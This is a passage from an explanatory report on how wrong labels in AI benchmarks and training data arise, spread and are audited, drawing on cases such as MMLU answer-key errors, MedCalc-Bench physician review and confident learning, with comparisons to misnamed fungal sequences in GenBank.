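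Muralidharan and colleagues did not measure whether the new names were more or less accurate, but some were almost certainly wrong. They tested 107 sequences from bacterial type strains where the classifier and a second database had agreed on the name, and 53 switched to another genus after the team added artificial sequences. The experiment covers only one simple classifier, and larger neural networks may be less sensitive to a single example. Still, it shows that a retrained classifier can rename sequences it had previously named correctly, whereas a copied name affects only later records.

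### Keeping predictions out of the training data

The simplest precaution is to train only on labels that come from experiments. *EZpred*, published in November 2026, describes an enzyme model trained on 30,592 proteins whose labels its developers classed as experimental. That excludes most copied errors, but the dataset is only about 1/735 the size of Kim and colleagues', and many enzymes will have few examples or none. The developers also grouped similar proteins before dividing the data, to keep close relatives out of opposite sides of the training and test split.

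Muralidharan and colleagues accept that some computed labels are unavoidable, such as those for bacteria that nobody has grown in culture. They recommend checking how much changing a few training examples alters a classifier's output, and having people verify the most influential examples. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues want every prediction to come with an estimate of its uncertainty.

Pop and colleagues direct most of their five recommendations at funders and professional societies. They want better training in data handling, research into how errors spread, fuller records of where data came from, money for maintaining databases, and regular measurements of progress. Most of this would help with ordinary errors too. The records of where data came from address the loop, because developers could use them to leave computed labels out of training data.

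Pop's group would also like those records to show which data points contributed to each prediction, so that curators who correct a source could find everything that depended on it. One accession number would be enough for a name copied from a BLAST result, but when a model is trained on millions of sequences, any of them might have influenced a given prediction. Measuring how much each one did is an unsolved research problem.

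## How are wrong labels in AI data found and corrected, and who can check them?

Most audits of AI data have two stages. Software or a group of models flags doubtful labels, then people who know the subject decide which ones are wrong. The first stage is cheap and can be very accurate, but it misses many errors, particularly those where the models make the same mistake. The second stage requires access to the data and something to check it against, so most outsiders cannot check private benchmarks, and almost nobody can check training data that developers keep secret.

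Few teams can skip the first stage. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, and reviewing every question in modern benchmarks by hand is prohibitively expensive, according to *Fantastic Bugs* (2025).

### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes how to find wrong labels using a classifier's predictions. The auditor trains a classifier on part of the data, uses it to predict the labels of the rest, and repeats this with different parts until every item has a prediction from a model that was not trained on it. A model trained on the item could repeat a wrong label that it had memorised.

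Each class then gets a threshold, the average probability the model assigns to that class across the items labelled with it. An item probably belongs to a class if the model's probability for that class reaches the threshold. If several classes reach their thresholds, the method picks the most probable one. If that class differs from the item's label, the method flags the label as possibly wrong.

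Suppose eight photographs show either true or false chanterelles.

| Photograph | Label | Probability of "true" | Probability of "false" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | 0.95 | 0.05 | Probably true |
| 2 | True | 0.95 | 0.05 | Probably true |
| 3 | True | 0.90 | 0.10 | Probably true |
| 4 | True | 0.20 | 0.80 | Probably false, so the label is suspect |
| 5 | False | 0.25 | 0.75 | Probably false |
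| 6 | False | 0.30 | 0.70 | Probably false |
| 7 | False | 0.35 | 0.65 | Probably false |
| 8 | False | 0.70 | 0.30 | Reaches neither threshold |

The threshold for "true" is (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.20) ÷ 4 = 0.75, and the same calculation gives 0.60 for "false". The model's predictions differ from the labels of photographs 4 and 8, but the method flags only photograph 4. The model usually gives true chanterelles a probability higher than 0.70, so that score is not enough evidence that photograph 8 shows one. After scaling the counts to the number of labels in each class, the method estimates that one label in eight is wrong.

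Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied the method to ten widely used test sets. They had five online workers look at each suspect item they checked, and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers thought it fitted. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the suspected errors. The estimated error rate averaged 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to 10.1% for a set of quick sketches.

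The 3.3% was a minimum, because nobody checked the items that the method had not flagged. In ImageNet, workers confirmed errors in 2,916 of the 5,440 flagged images, which is 5.8% of the whole set. In 597 of the 2,916, they saw both the labelled object and the suggested alternative, which many people would not call an error. Leaving these out gives 4.6%, compared with the 11.1% that Guo calculated from a complete relabelling. The standards differ a little, but the 2021 audit probably found less than half of ImageNet's wrong labels.

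The method also assumes that the chance of a particular mistake depends only on an item's true class. This is often reasonable, since people mislabel leopards as jaguars far more often than as bathtubs. But a classifier trained on systematic errors learns to repeat them, so its predictions match the wrong labels.

Guo found that a difficulty filter works much like an error detector. Among the ImageNet pictures that 66 classifiers all misclassified, 61% had wrong labels. Guo also ranked ImageNet's pictures by the average probability the classifiers gave to the label, and took the same number from the bottom. In that set, 58% had wrong labels, and the two sets shared 77% of their pictures. A benchmark builder who keeps only the pictures every model fails is in effect publishing the output of an error detector.

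### Twelve models against the answer key

In a preprint dated December 1, 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used a simpler test than Land and Bikel's item response theory. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they put 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and picked out the 69 on which all 12 gave the same answer, which differed from the answer key.

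The answer key was wrong on 63 of the 69 suspect questions, and the other six remain unresolved, so at least 91% of the suspicions were justified. The models had the right answer to 61 of the 63. One of the remaining two had no fully correct option, and for the second, experts chose an option that matched neither the key nor the models' answer. Reviewers for MMLU-Redux had already caught 34 of the 63 errors, and the other 29 were newly found.

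One of the 69 questions is about what happens to US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP) when an American buys an entertainment system made in China. The answer key lists both as falling. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, the standard textbook answer, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

The test misses more errors than it finds. The 5,406 questions include 85 whose keys MMLU-Redux had corrected, and all 12 models agreed on a different answer from the original key for only 34 of them (40%). The test misses an error if even one model picks the keyed answer or a third option. If it catches 40% of all wrong keys, there are about 157 in total, or 2.9% of the questions, since it found 63. This estimate is rough because the errors that human reviewers noticed may be easier or harder for models to catch than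 the rest.

### Models, then physicians

MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can read a patient's notes and calculate a medical score, such as stroke risk. Its builders used GPT-3.5 to match notes with 55 kinds of score, GPT-4 to extract the relevant facts, and scripts to do the arithmetic. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), Ye, Tawfik and colleagues checked the 1,047 test answers in three steps.

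In the first, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the notes, the published answer and a record of how the builders had derived it. They ran it five times on each question and flagged the 279 answers (26.6%) in which at least four runs found a serious fault. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin, and in another, a script counted part of a coma score twice. Another answer applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low.

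In the second step, the same model worked out each score from the notes without seeing the published answer. At least four of five runs generally had to agree, though the team sometimes accepted three if another run came close. This produced new answers for 887 questions, of which 220 differed from the published answer by more than 5%. For another 66 questions, the score could not be calculated from the notes. Together these make up 27.3% of the test set. This is almost the same percentage as in the first step, but the match is only weak confirmation because the same model produced both figures.

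Physicians then recalculated 50 of the most disputed scores without seeing either answer. Their results matched the published answer in 10 cases and the new one in 37. The new answers are much better, but the physicians still disagreed with them in about a quarter of these cases. When such a disagreement came from a misread scoring rule, the team also corrected other questions that used the same rule.

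Ye and colleagues say that at least 27% of the test answers are probably wrong or impossible to calculate. The physicians' results suggest that the true share could be lower. Physicians found the published answer wrong in 80% of the 50 disputes they saw. If that rate held for all 286 disputes, 229 answers would be wrong, or 22% of the test set. The share could be lower still, because physicians saw the largest disagreements, or higher, because the 160 questions on which Gemini's runs did not agree may contain more errors.

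The wrong answers affected both scores and training. Four leading models scored 62.5% to 69.4% against the published answers, 16 to 23 points lower than against the corrected ones. Ye and colleagues also trained two copies of Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, rewarding one for matching the published answers and the other for matching the corrected ones. Both copies started at 28% correct on the physicians' 50 cases. The copy trained on the published answers reached 38.4%, and the copy trained on the corrected answers reached 51.9%.

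That gap is about seven cases, all from the most disputed part of the benchmark, so its size is uncertain. The gap was 8.7 points on the 887 questions, but the new answers used to grade them came from the same pipeline that supplied the second copy's rewards. The advantage on related medical tests was about one point.

### A reviewer told to defend the key

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested 12 models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. On 107 questions, none of the models gave the answer in the benchmark's answer key. On 94 of those, at least eight models chose the same answer. Many of the key's answers to these questions looked wrong, but an auditor who knows that the models agree may be too quick to side with them.

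The answer keys therefore went through two automated reviews. Claude Opus 5.5, which was not one of the 12 models, first examined 612 questions and objected to 136 of the keys. A second reviewer, told to defend the key, then considered each objection, and 125 of the 136 objections still stood.

| Questions | Examined | First objections | Objections that survived | Key simply wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
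| All 12 models missed | 107 | 68 | 65 | 18 |
| The four best models disagreed | 445 | 68 | 60 | 4 |
| Random sample that all 12 answered correctly | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 125 surviving objections, only 22 were that the answer key was simply wrong; 3 were that it was outdated, 37 that another answer was defensible, and 63 that the question was ambiguous. Removing all 125 questions did not change the models' ranking. No clinician has judged the disputed keys, so the objections are well argued but unconfirmed.

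Having a second reviewer defend the answer key should remove weak objections, but here it removed only 11 of them (8%). Either the first review was already careful, or the second reviewer had the same knowledge and gaps. A defender who could consult the original exam's explanation would test the objections more rigorously.

### When models share a mistake

Ten fungal records with the same wrong name may all come from one misidentification. Similarly, models can share a mistake because their developers train them on much of the same web text.

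Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, measured how often models choose the same option against the answer key on MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions about pictures. When two of their three models both disagreed with the key, they chose the same option 64% to 74% of the time. Shuffling the answers between questions lowered this to 26% or 27%. On 134 questions, every model whose answer the software could read chose the same option against the key. The team treats these questions only as candidates for human review.

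Choosing models from different developers doesn't necessarily help. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a Gemma model and a large Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. A second model helped most when its errors differed most from the first one's, but the experiment tested only six arrangements.

Adding more models has limited value if their errors are correlated. For an average of *n* equally reliable models, where *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two, the number of independent models that would be equally informative is

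*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

If *r* is 0.5, twelve models are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than two.

Yet Yue and Vance's 12 models were nearly always right when they agreed against the key. The reason is that they knew the answers to most MMLU questions, so they seldom had a shared mistake to make. Let π be the share of wrong keys, *u* the chance that all the models unite against a wrong key, and *v* the chance that they unite against a right one. The share of disputes in which the key is wrong is then

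π*u* ÷ [π*u* + (1 − π)*v*]

With π at 3% and *u* at 40%, which are close to the estimates for MMLU, the result depends heavily on *v*.

| How often models unite against a right key (*v*) | Disputes in which the key is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 55% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 20% | 6% |

A hard benchmark can be near the bottom of this table. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight candidate answers to each medical question. On MedXpertQA, a set for experts, all eight agreed on 29% of the questions, and 79% of those unanimous answers differed from the answer key. These disagreements made up about 23% of the benchmark. If 3% of the answers in the key were wrong, those errors could explain at most about 13% of the disagreements.

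Showing a model evidence against its answer helps a little. On three easier medical datasets, it overturned 14% to 26.5% of the unanimous answers that differed from the answer key, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of those that matched it.

*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) describes a small manual check of three suspect questions from GPQA Diamond. Only one had independent evidence that its answer key was wrong. Another was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice.

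Checking whether copies of a question have the same answer has similar limits. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 15 years of Taiwan's national exams and found 31,312 groups of repeated questions. Comparing the official answers within each group is much like comparing near-identical fungal sequences that have different names. The answers agreed in 99.91% of the groups, and only two groups had a real conflict. This is good evidence that the team extracted the answers accurately, but weaker evidence that the answers are right, because examiners who reuse a question may also reuse its answer.

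### Checking what nobody flagged

An audit that examines only suspicious items can measure how many of its suspicions are right, but not how many errors it missed. For that, someone has to check a random sample of the other items. If *F* of *N* items are suspicious, a share *p* of those are wrong, and a share *r* of the sampled others are wrong, the estimated number of errors is

*Fp* + (*N* − *F*)*r*

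Suppose a reviewer checks 200 of the 5,337 questions that Yue and Vance's models did not flag and finds four wrong answer keys. That would suggest about 107 wrong keys among all the unflagged questions, although with a sample this small the true number could plausibly be from 30 to 270.

The auditor found no errors in the 60 random questions in the medical audit, which shows that it does not object to every key. In the HH-RLHF audit, by contrast, Gemini rejected 18.4% of labels picked at random. But an error rate of just under 5% would still produce no errors in 60 questions one time in 20, and 5% of the 1,448 questions that all 12 models answered "correctly" would be 72 wrong keys. The auditor was also a model, so it could easily have missed a mistake that the key and the other models shared, just as Guo's model judges missed most of the wrong labels that a person found in ImageNet-A.

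Huang and colleagues used a filter to remove 6,113 exam questions that needed a missing picture. They carefully checked whether it had deleted sound questions, but not whether it had missed faulty ones. When they later reviewed all 148 subjects, they withdrew another 2,180 questions, most of which also needed a picture. The filter had missed the picture questions because it looked for phrases that refer to a figure, and these questions didn't use them.

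Auditors can also plant errors and count how many a reviewer finds. Huang and colleagues tested the model that checked another of their question sets this way, and the model caught every planted error. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so this test should supplement a random sample, not replace it. Such tests matter because a model judge may approve nearly everything. On Huang and colleagues' panel of three model judges, two approved 92% to 99% of the items they reviewed, so the third made nearly all the real decisions.

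Some tests catch only certain kinds of fault. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, replaced the wrong options in multiple-choice questions with city names and looked for questions that models still got wrong. This can reveal garbled or confusing questions, but it is poor at detecting an answer key that is wrong but plausible. If the key to the false chanterelle question is "Cantharellales" and the other options are cities, a model will choose "Cantharellales" and the error will go unnoticed.

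### Who can check a label?

| | Fungal record in GenBank | Public benchmark | Private benchmark | Undisclosed training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the label | The submitter, often with the help of a search | Exam writers, specialists, online workers or models | Often specialists | Annotators, users or models |
| What can settle a dispute | The voucher or type specimen, if there is one | A calculation, a proof, published research or the picture itself | The same, for people with access | The same, for people with access |
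| Who can change it | The submitter, with a few exceptions | The maintainers, though anyone can usually publish a corrected copy | The owner | The developer |
| Cost of an expert check | About two working days per name at Montricher | From a glance at a picture to days for a hard proof | The same | Often small for each label, but there may be millions |
| Can anyone trace copies? | Seldom | Often, by matching text or pictures | Mainly the owner | Mainly the developer |

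The most important difference is that a benchmark question usually contains most of what a checker needs, whereas a fungal record without a voucher specimen does not. A mathematician can solve the problem again, and a physician can recalculate a stroke risk from the same notes.

AI data do not always have this advantage. The Omni-MATH question that lost its diagram is much like a record without a voucher. A preference label records one person's judgement. Asking more people would show how common that judgement is, but it would not show that the first person made a mistake.

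In both fields, finding suspected errors costs far less than judging them. Nananukul and Kejriwal paid about $61 to put all 3,076 medical questions to 12 models, and a BLAST search is also cheap. Expert time is the scarce resource, and it is better used on benchmarks than on sequence databases because benchmark experts can start with the disputed items and usually reach a decision.

### Public, private and undisclosed data

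Anyone can download MMLU, run models on it and publish a list of wrong answer keys. Yue and Vance needed no permission from its creators. Outsiders can also publish a corrected edition, such as MMLU-Redux or CleanCoNLL, but they can't make anyone use it.

Some public benchmarks, including MedMCQA and ImageNet, keep their test labels private. MedMCQA's makers use the secret answers to score submitted models. Without access to the test labels, Nananukul and Kejriwal used MedMCQA's validation questions, and Northcutt and colleagues checked ImageNet's validation labels. Neither audit shows how many of the private labels are wrong.

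Keeping a benchmark's questions and answers secret stops models from memorising them, but it also makes the owner responsible for finding the errors. Epoch AI eventually reviewed FrontierMath and published the number of corrections, but outsiders could not have done that review. To give users a reason to trust the scores without making the questions public, an owner could let a few independent specialists check a random sample in confidence and publish the error rate they find.

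Outsiders can check the least when a developer does not disclose its training data. They can see that a model makes a suspicious mistake, but not whether it learned the mistake from a label. Land and Bikel had this problem with the reward model that agreed unusually often with wrong benchmark labels. The developer can run any of the audits described above on its own data, but nobody else can verify the result.

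### Which curation practices could carry over?

Keeping the evidence for each label would probably help most. MedCalc-Bench's builders published the facts that GPT-4 had extracted and the rules for calculating each score, so Ye and colleagues could see which step had gone wrong. MMLU lacks such a record, and *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) says that its errors are hard to trace because the creators documented the labelling poorly. Some errors are simple slips, such as recording C when the source gave B, which anyone could correct quickly with a link to the original exam.

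Outside annotations already exist, but usually in separate files. Nananukul and Kejriwal released their disputed questions with the arguments on both sides for clinicians to review. Someone who downloads the original benchmark won't see those arguments, just as a BLAST user may not see a correction in UNITE. Sites that host datasets could display outside corrections next to each item, as the European Nucleotide Archive does with UNITE's. They would need rules for disagreements, because the medical audit found far more debatable answer keys than plainly wrong ones.

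Stable identifiers would make copied questions easier to find. Huang and colleagues had to make their own from the text of each question and its options, and used them to find 2,948 questions that were already in TMMLU+, an earlier Taiwanese benchmark. This method finds exact copies but would miss a rewritten question. The identifier should also point to the text of the answer, not just its letter. When the team compared the answer letters of repeated questions within TMMLU+, they found 322 apparent conflicts, all but one of which arose because the options were in a different order.

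Some benchmarks already use version numbers, which take little effort to add. FrontierMath has a second version, and MedCalc-Bench's builders have released versions 1.1 and 1.2. But people may keep using the old version. Ye and colleagues audited version 1.0 of MedCalc-Bench because most published scores relied on it, and their analysis suggests that Anthropic also used it for the results it announced in January 2026. Readers can tell which scores are comparable if the people reporting them state the version.

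Notifying the makers of dependent datasets is the least developed of these practices. Huang and colleagues publish a list of the questions they withdrew, which is enough for a careful user but does not alert anyone who copied those questions earlier. GenBank has the same weakness because the archives do not track who uses a sequence. The problem may be easier to fix in AI, where dataset and model pages often name their sources. Jewitt and colleagues used these links to follow licences, and a hosting site could use them to send corrections to the makers of dependent datasets and models, though it would miss copies that do not name their source.
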